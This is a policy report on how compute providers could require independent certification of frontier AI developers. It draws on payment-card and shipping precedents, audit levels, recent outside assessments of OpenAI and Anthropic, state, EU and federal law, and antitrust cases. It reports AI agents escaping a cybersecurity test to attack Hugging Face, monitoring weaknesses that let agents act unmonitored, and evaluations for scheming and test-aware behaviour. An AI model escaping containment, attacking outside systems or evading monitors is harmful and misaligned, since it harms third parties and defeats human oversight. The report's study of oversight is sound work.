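| Who writes the standard | A council founded by the card networks | An alliance that Google helps to steer | The classification societies, with some common rules |
| Who pays the assessor | The merchant or processor | The app's developer | The shipowner |
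| What the gatekeeper sees | Usually an attestation; the network can demand the full report | A letter, plus what Google's own review shows | The insurer sees the ship's certificate and can ask for more |
| Enforcement against large customers | Visa took Heartland off a list but let it keep processing | Little public evidence | Port inspectors can hold a single ship without closing the owner's business |

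Compute providers could easily copy Google's limit of 100 users. A new developer could rent enough chips to begin work, but too few to train a frontier model, while the certifier examined it.

The shipping rule on changing classification societies would also work with only a few developers. If Tarn left its certifier, the new one would have to read the old file and confirm that Tarn had fixed every outstanding weakness. The old certifier might object to sharing its methods with a competitor, so the scheme owner could pass on only the list of weaknesses.

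A provider could copy the card networks' rule that a certificate is no defence after a breach. Tarn would then have to keep looking for weaknesses that its certifier had missed. The contract could also require a deeper examination after any serious security incident, as acquirers can for a merchant that has lost card data. Both rules would give Tarn a reason to hide a break-in, as Heartland may have done, so concealing a break-in should carry a heavier penalty than having one.

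Supervision of the gatekeeper would be harder to copy. A bank that ignores a careless merchant may have to pay a fine to the card network, but nobody has similar power over a compute provider. A chip maker could write the assessment requirement into its sales contracts, but this would not bind Google or Amazon when they rent out chips they designed themselves. Banks and marine insurers also lose money directly when thieves steal card data or a ship sinks, while a compute provider may not have a similar stake.

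The threat to cut off a customer is also weaker when a company has few customers. A bank with 10,000 equally valuable merchants gives up 0.01% of its fees by dropping one, while a compute provider with five equally valuable developers would give up 20% of its rent. Visa's treatment of Heartland suggests that even a network with many customers hesitates to drop one that is important enough. A compute provider could still use the milder penalty that Visa chose, removal from a public list, but this would matter to Tarn only if its insurers, investors or customers read the list.

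Published league tables of certifiers would not work for frontier AI because there would be too few results to compare. Suppose port inspectors detain 2% of the ships that a strict society certifies and 5% of those that a lax one certifies. After 1,000 inspections of each, the strict society would have about 20 detentions and the lax one about 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance. After five inspections of each, there is a 90% chance that the strict society has no detentions and a 77% chance that the lax one has none. A scheme for frontier developers would therefore have to judge its certifiers by reading their work.

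Having only a few developers makes outside assessment easier in one respect. Card networks let most merchants assess themselves because nobody could examine millions of shops in depth, and Google's cheaper assessments cover only part of an app for similar reasons. A scheme with five developers could send specialists to all of them.

The card networks could also impose one standard on every acquirer. Compute providers have no equivalent body setting rules for them, so they would have to agree on a common condition among themselves, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals about whom they will supply.

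## What outside assessors of frontier developers have managed so far

Even if compute providers agreed on a common condition, they would still need someone who can examine a frontier developer. A few organisations have begun to do this, and during 2026 developers let them see much more than before. A certifier would have to decide whether what it found was good enough, but so far these assessors have reported their findings and left that decision to others.

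### How thorough an examination has to be

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's own account. They call the cost estimates in the table very uncertain. The last column gives their January 2026 view of when each level would be possible.

| Level | Access | Duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness |
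|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Skills that take expert effort to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Months at least | Sloppy safety work; broken policies in the areas examined; selective reporting of tests; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
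| 3: high | Everything inside every model, the training data, and authority to examine any decision | Several years | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

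Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but they leave open which level each purpose needs. Level 1 would be too low for Tarn, whose certifier found two contractors who could each copy the weights on their own. A level 1 auditor would probably have missed them, because it accepts most of what the company says and can't detect a gap between the company's documents and its practice. A level 2 auditor checks practice directly in the areas it samples. It also repeats some of the company's own tests, which would be required for Tarn's second certificate, on completed tests.

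Tarn's certificate covers one training run, and only a level 3 auditor could confirm that Tarn isn't secretly running another elsewhere. The provider's billing records would provide some of the evidence, but only for its own chips. A realistic scheme would therefore require level 2 and state on each certificate that the certifier did not look for hidden runs. At $1 million, the examination would cost about 0.3% of Tarn's $293 million order. The pooled levy discussed earlier would raise only about a seventh of the examination's cost.

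Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a thorough audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. An audit of a developer's public model may miss an internal version with far wider permissions. An audited model can also become more dangerous after the developer connects it to a new tool. And a developer may defend its public service well while leaving the servers that store its weights exposed. This last gap is a practical concern for a compute provider that cares about theft, since at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen.

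### Checking a developer against its own framework

A certifier could check a developer against its safety framework, a document that sets out what the developer will do as its models become more dangerous. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. It proposes that outsiders review whether each company does what its framework promises, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

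They separate this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the promises would be enough if the company kept them. A compute provider needs both answers, because if Tarn's framework promised only to "consider" testing for dangerous skills, Tarn could comply by briefly discussing the tests and never running them.

Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the framework's text into specific measures before the review. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to interpret each vague phrase during the review. For example, a promise to "limit access to weights" could become a list of approved people, a second person's approval for each copy, and a monthly check that departed employees have lost their access. The reviewer can then mark each measure as present or absent. In a certification scheme, the scheme owner would translate the text.

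In the most thorough review that Homewood and colleagues propose, one of the four largest accounting firms would work with AI specialists. Each year, they would read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the technical systems, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in the most important areas. In the cheapest version, an accounting firm would read only documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company would delay nothing. A developer could announce that it had passed an outside review after either version, so a provider should find out which one the developer bought.

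Outside reviews can create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend recording which files a reviewer opens. They also say that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have hidden from senior managers, but may hold back if they fear the consequences.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, is more cautious about outside assessment. Its report describes three uses for assessors, who can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or checking their logic, try different methods to see whether the conclusions hold, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says that outside assessment can complement but not replace a developer's internal safety work, and that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and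 depths" most likely to produce useful results.

Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when to call in an outside assessor and how much to show them. If compute providers required a certificate, developers would lose part of that choice, so the Forum's members have an interest in keeping assessment flexible. Their report is more persuasive on the practical obstacles, because independent researchers describe the same ones. It finds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, results from different assessors are hard to compare.

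### What assessors did in the summer of 2026

Until recently, most assessors tested a nearly finished model from outside. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly this way. OpenAI gave METR access over the internet to the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

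In July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

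METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To read everything once in six eight-hour days, three people would each have had to read eight items a minute. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' work often missed important details or was wrong and overconfident.

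The investigation shows that outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident from a developer's internal records. But the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look. Tarn's certifier would have to search a similar volume of records without knowing whether they contained a problem. An AI system that missed an important detail could cause a false pass.

A second exercise at OpenAI was closer to an inspection. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including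 one through which agents could have taken hundreds of actions unmonitored.

OpenAI told the assessors, METR and Redwood, that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the repairs. A certifier would have to retest before issuing a certificate. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The assessors could not disclose what it removed. A compute provider would see less than this summary, but it would learn whether the developer had passed, which OpenAI did not ask the assessors to decide.

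METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report, on whether the company's models might act against their developer's wishes in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight, because the reviewers worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Still, an assessor that reads only the developer's report can find flaws in its arguments but can't check whether its factual statements are true.

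### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for this. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. The risk depends partly on the company's procedures and monitoring, which nobody can assess by querying the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports the first reason, since the agents broke out during development.

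The consulting firm Accenture is the first company to serve as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would pay their own costs.

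Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would not meet Brundage and colleagues' level 3 standards of independence, which require the money to come from someone other than the company being assessed. Even at level 2, they want auditors to earn their income from a range of clients and disclose the terms of each engagement. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but giving Anthropic a failing assessment would also put the two companies' joint business at risk.

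METR has also received employee-level access at Anthropic. Security specialists who commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed this, but one of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

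### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessment, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of outside assessment under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi gives the fullest account of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoting them at length.

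| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One run only; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still lacks an agreed scope |
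| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of trained models are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims it will check: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it, and that the model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can see code, training data, the rewards and reasoning from certain training runs, and versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according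 to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

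Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed training run, although OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's six weeks could not end before 28 December, so these agreements have not yet produced results.

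Critics say the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, thinks a truly independent investigation would let the company decide less of the scope. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

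thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a compute provider, this is the more important gap. Homewood and colleagues described this kind of compliance review, and it is most of what Tarn's certifier would do. OpenAI has given outsiders some of the access that level 2 requires, including its code, training records and unreleased models, but they will use it to investigate research questions about particular models.

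A certifier would also have to treat missing evidence differently. When OpenAI withholds evidence, Apollo can write that it could not assess the question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under the deadline suggested earlier, Tarn's certifier would refuse a certificate if Tarn withheld evidence.

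### Staff, money and the risk of talking

The same few organisations keep appearing in these arrangements. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has staff inside Anthropic and is about to examine a training run at OpenAI. It is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. METR would be hard to replace, and its staff see the work of two direct competitors. Reuters reported in October that laboratories worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, according to CNA.

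Non-profits that cover their own costs still depend on the developer for access. They also need donors, and the largest developers have far more money than any non-profit that examines them.

People also move between assessors and developers. Beth Barnes, one of the METR reviewers of Anthropic's report, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. This is partly unavoidable, since few people learn how a frontier model is trained without working for a company that trains one. Such experience helps assessors know where to look, but those who hope to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Companies can also form closer ties. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, The Information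 reported, and Goodfire turned it down.

Assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, who takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, the reported reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. All three argue that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

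OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company has to be able to punish an employee who gives away secrets, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the three researchers shared. But even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who sees a problem there now has a reason to say less to an assessor. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

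Tarn's contract should avoid this uncertainty by stating what any employee may tell the certifier without asking permission. It could allow everything within the certificate's scope except the weights and customers' private data. Tarn would lose some control over its secrets, but it has already agreed to show the certifier the same material. The certifier would also learn from employees about things that Tarn's managers had left out, which it often could not discover any other way.

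### From findings to a pass mark

Evaluators report what they find. A certifier also needs a standard for what to examine, a pass mark, and a rule for missing evidence. METR and Redwood's finding that agents could evade OpenAI's monitoring was useful, but no standard specifies whether a developer with such a weakness fails or how long it has to fix it.

Evaluators often word their findings as comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. A developer can infer that the new model is probably not much worse than the old ones, but a compute provider can't treat the finding as a pass, because nobody has established that the old models were safe enough.

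It would also be hard to set a pass mark on the test itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so developers rely on limited tests and observations. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is measuring heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use. Such a test can rank models, but a score of 95% doesn't mean that a model will behave well 95% of the time. OpenAI's test understated how well these models behaved in use, and another test could overstate it.

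The table applies this to conditions a provider might want to impose. The judgements follow from the evidence above and would change as standards develop.

| Condition | What a pass could mean | Ready for certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can copy the weights | The number of accounts is within the limit, and a trial copy by one person fails | Yes, at level 2 |
| The developer follows its own testing plan | Records and interviews confirm each step for the previous model | Yes, once the scheme owner has turned the plan into a checklist |
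| The developer has tested the finished model | The agreed tests took place, and the certifier got the same results on a sample | Partly; nobody has agreed on which skills to test or how hard to try |
| Monitoring catches misbehaving agents | Skilled testers fail to evade it within a fixed time | Partly; assessors can find weaknesses, but there is no agreed pass mark |
| The developer has no hidden training runs | Computing records account for all its chips | No, except for chips at a provider that shares its records |
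| A future model will be safe | No known test would establish this | No |

Security controls come first because outsiders already know how to check them. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security. Neither would satisfy Tarn's provider by itself, for reasons given earlier, but both rely on trained auditors with settled methods. A security firm could examine Tarn's permissions and logs in 2027 without waiting for a science of AI evaluation. It would be less able to judge whether Tarn could keep out a state's hackers, and the certificate should not imply that Tarn could.

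A certifier can't promise that a future model will be safe. Once the model exists, the certifier could report only which tests were run, by whom and for how long. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) was still offering lessons for "emerging standards". Some risks may never fit a checklist. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that the underlying problem was the companies' culture. A certifier could note that Tarn's engineers were afraid to report problems, but would struggle to define how much fear counts as a failure.

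A scheme could begin with what is ready. The first certificate, on security and readiness to test, could have a definite pass mark. For the second, the standard could require that an outside evaluator chosen by the scheme owner has tested the finished model, had the access it asked for and received Tarn's written answer to every finding. A certifier can verify all of that. But Tarn could meet the requirement with a model that the evaluator considered dangerous, so someone would still have to read the findings and decide whether Tarn's staff may use the model. Until there is an agreed pass mark, that decision is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a public body has a better claim to make it than a certifier or a compute provider.

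## What the law now provides and what it leaves out

Several governments now have rules on outside assessment of AI developers, and California is preparing to recognise the auditors who do these assessments. A compute provider could use some of these measures, mainly to check who a certifier is. But as of early December 2026, none of the rules described here requires a provider to ask for a certificate, and no court has decided who is liable if a provider relies on one that turns out to be false.

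### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Under AB 1405, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, in which the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation if the auditor demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks.

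Registered auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assess their own earlier work, or assign someone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the same subject at the developer. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Such a rule would have preserved Trustwave's papers on Heartland until 2018, the year the insurers sued. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

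The rule on payment is weaker. A verification organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This forbids an open bribe, but the developer can still hire a different organisation the next year. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, quotes evaluators expressing this worry: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

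A certificate issued for a compute provider might fall outside these laws. A covered audit examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, not with a rental contract. If Tarn's certifier checked only the conditions in Tarn's contract, the rules on registration, independence and records would probably not apply. This is an inference from the definition, and no court or agency is known to have ruled on it. The provider could avoid the problem by requiring the examination to also cover SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. An audit of whether Tarn follows its framework would fit the definition if Tarn is large enough for SB 53 to apply.

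Under SB 813, the agency must also judge verification organisations on their ability to assess a model "in operation". Tarn's first certificate covers security and readiness before the model exists, so a state designation would be little evidence of whether a certifier can do that work.

Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The state's register will list auditors but not the results of their audits. A verification organisation's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding. A provider could look up Tarn's certifier in the state's register but would still need the scheme's own register to check whether Tarn's certificate is valid.

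BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated organisation even where other checks would suit them better. Compute providers could create that expectation themselves. If the few with enough chips all demanded a certificate from a designated organisation, voluntary certification would become compulsory for anyone who rents from them.

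An audit has a modest effect on a developer's liability. If someone sues over harm from a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury occurred, unless the victim could show otherwise. The final law lets a court consider how thorough the audit was, which makes a lenient certificate less valuable. An audit may not help the compute provider, because a company that only rents out chips arguably does not develop, modify or use the model.

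Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must also open the register in 2027, though the account on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Tarn's certifier would work in March and April 2027, so the provider could not yet require a state-designated organisation.

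### What California may do next

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The agency consulted four outside experts and produced a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. Under its proposals, the state would set minimum standards for large developers and license the verification organisations. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

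This would add the second reader that the proposed arrangement lacks. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them. That would adopt one part of the Gujarat reform, but the agency would still have to decide who pays the auditors and whether anyone back-checks their results.

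The state could order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it. According to Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a Jordanian news report, developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to stop training. Providers would then help stop a dangerous training run, but this requirement would not make them check a developer before it starts one.

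None of these recommendations is binding. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week to prepare agencies for new bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). One senator has already proposed mandatory safety evaluations. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on independent verification, but he does not take office until 4 January. The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then adjourns until 4 January, so a legislative expert quoted in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) expects lawmakers to take up AI regulation in January.

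### Illinois, the European Union and Washington

Illinois has the strongest audit duty of any state described here. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. They must also publish a safety framework and update it annually. The Act has rules on auditors' access, on keeping records and on publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The third state, Virginia, has asked a commission how it should license auditors.)

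A compute provider could ask for a copy of the Illinois audit at little extra cost to the developer. But a yearly audit might take place eight months before a training run begins, and an audit of the developer's general practices might not mention the site where the new model will train. The provider could use the audit as a starting point and add a shorter examination of the particular run.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group, and Tarn's run would use about eleven times as much. If Tarn rents its chips, the provider owns much of that infrastructure, but Tarn is still responsible for protecting it.

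Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator early enough and can't find one. Developers could realistically need the second exception, because few organisations do this work. A developer reports to the EU's AI Office around the time it puts the model on the market, which is too late to help a provider decide whether to release chips for training.

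Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the code as model developers, but it doesn't require them to ask anything of the developers that rent their chips.

The White House accord has the same gap. According to National Law Review, it calls for each company to have internal controls during training and deployment and an internal team that checks them, in addition to the outside auditor and board committee described earlier. The accord sets no qualifications for the auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish a report. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and Google, which makes its own and rents them out, both signed it, but neither promised to withhold chips from a company that fails its audit.

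A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national system for licensing verification organisations. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

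According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, the bill would have a verification organisation judge every six months whether the very largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The organisation would have access to each company's operations and records, and would send its result to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. For other large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending, an auditor would check only whether they follow their own framework. Homewood and colleagues draw the same distinction between adequacy and compliance.

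Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that the bill would also override some state laws. The audit duty in Illinois is an obvious candidate, so a provider should not write a contract that depends on one state's law surviving. The bill is making little progress for now. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled, and later that month a member of the House was still calling for a committee vote. No vote is publicly known to have followed. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

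| Instrument | Who must be assessed | By whom | Against what | Who sees the result | Compute provider's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | A registered auditor, with optional state designation | Duties under state law | The auditor's client; no public list of results | None |
| California's November recommendations | Large developers | A licensed verification organisation | State standards | State regulators, without redactions | Help with emergency shutdowns, according to one press report |
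| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | An independent auditor | The developer's safety duties under the Act | The developer, and others under the publication rules | None known |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Outside evaluators, if available | The code and the developer's own risk limits | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | None |
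| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | An outside auditor | The company's own controls | A committee of its board | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | An auditor or a licensed verification organisation | The developer's framework; for the largest, also whether it is adequate | For the largest, the developer and the Commerce Department | None known |

A provider could build on these instruments through its contract with Tarn. The contract could accept only registered auditors once the California register opens, and require Tarn to pass on the relevant part of any audit that Illinois requires. Tarn would have to agree to both terms, because the law gives the provider no right to the audit results.

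### Competition law and a shared certificate

A certificate requirement would be much harder to avoid if the main providers imposed it together, as discussed in earlier sections, but competition law is stricter about joint decisions than separate ones. In the United States, a company is generally free to choose its own customers, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). However, an agreement among competitors about whom they will supply can be an illegal boycott.

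The closest American case is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A trade association ran laboratories that awarded a seal of approval to gas burners, and member utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Radiant's burner failed the tests twice. The company claimed that the tests were not objective and that rival manufacturers had influenced them, and the Supreme Court allowed its lawsuit to go ahead. If several compute providers that competed with Tarn refused it chips because it lacked a certificate, Tarn's lawyers would certainly cite this case.

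A shared certificate is not necessarily illegal. The Supreme Court became less hostile to joint refusals to deal in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups with market power or control over something competitors need. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), it accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them on the merits, under procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result. The steel companies in that case had packed a meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic pipe out of a building standard.

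Compute providers would start from a weak position under *Northwest Wholesale*, because a handful of them control something frontier developers can hardly do without. They would need strong procedures to make up for it. An independent scheme owner, a published standard, certifiers with no ties to the providers and a quick appeal would all help.

Good intentions would not be enough to defend a common certificate under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Providers would therefore do better to argue that a common certificate helps the market work, for example by sparing developers four separate examinations, than that safety justifies less competition.

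The scheme owner could be liable as well. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers connected to one manufacturer used their positions in a standards body to suggest that a rival's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the body itself responsible. A 2004 law gives standards organisations some protection, including from triple damages if they notify the authorities of their work. It covers the use of a standard in certification, so it would help the scheme owner, but it doesn't protect participating companies, such as providers that agreed to turn Tarn away.

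In a similar case, *SCK and FNK v Commission* (1997), an EU court upheld the finding that a Dutch certification scheme for crane hire broke competition law by barring its members from hiring cranes from uncertified companies. One problem was that the scheme did not accept equivalent guarantees from other systems. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. An agreement to require the certificate would fail the last condition. That would not make the agreement illegal, but the providers would have to justify it in detail.

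*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined ways AI companies might cooperate on safety and found that some could conflict with EU competition law, though careful design could reduce the risk. The cases suggest a fairly safe design for certificates, though this is an inference and no authority has approved it. An independent body would publish the standard, and each provider would decide alone whether to require a certificate, from which customers, and above what size of run. Providers would also accept equivalent certificates from other schemes. They would not discuss customers with each other or agree to punish a provider that stayed out.

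This design would weaken the scheme, because any provider could leave to win a customer. It would also complicate the earlier suggestion that providers promise to report large runs they allow without a certificate. Such reports could show competitors how much compute each customer rents, so providers should send them to the scheme owner, which could delay publishing them.

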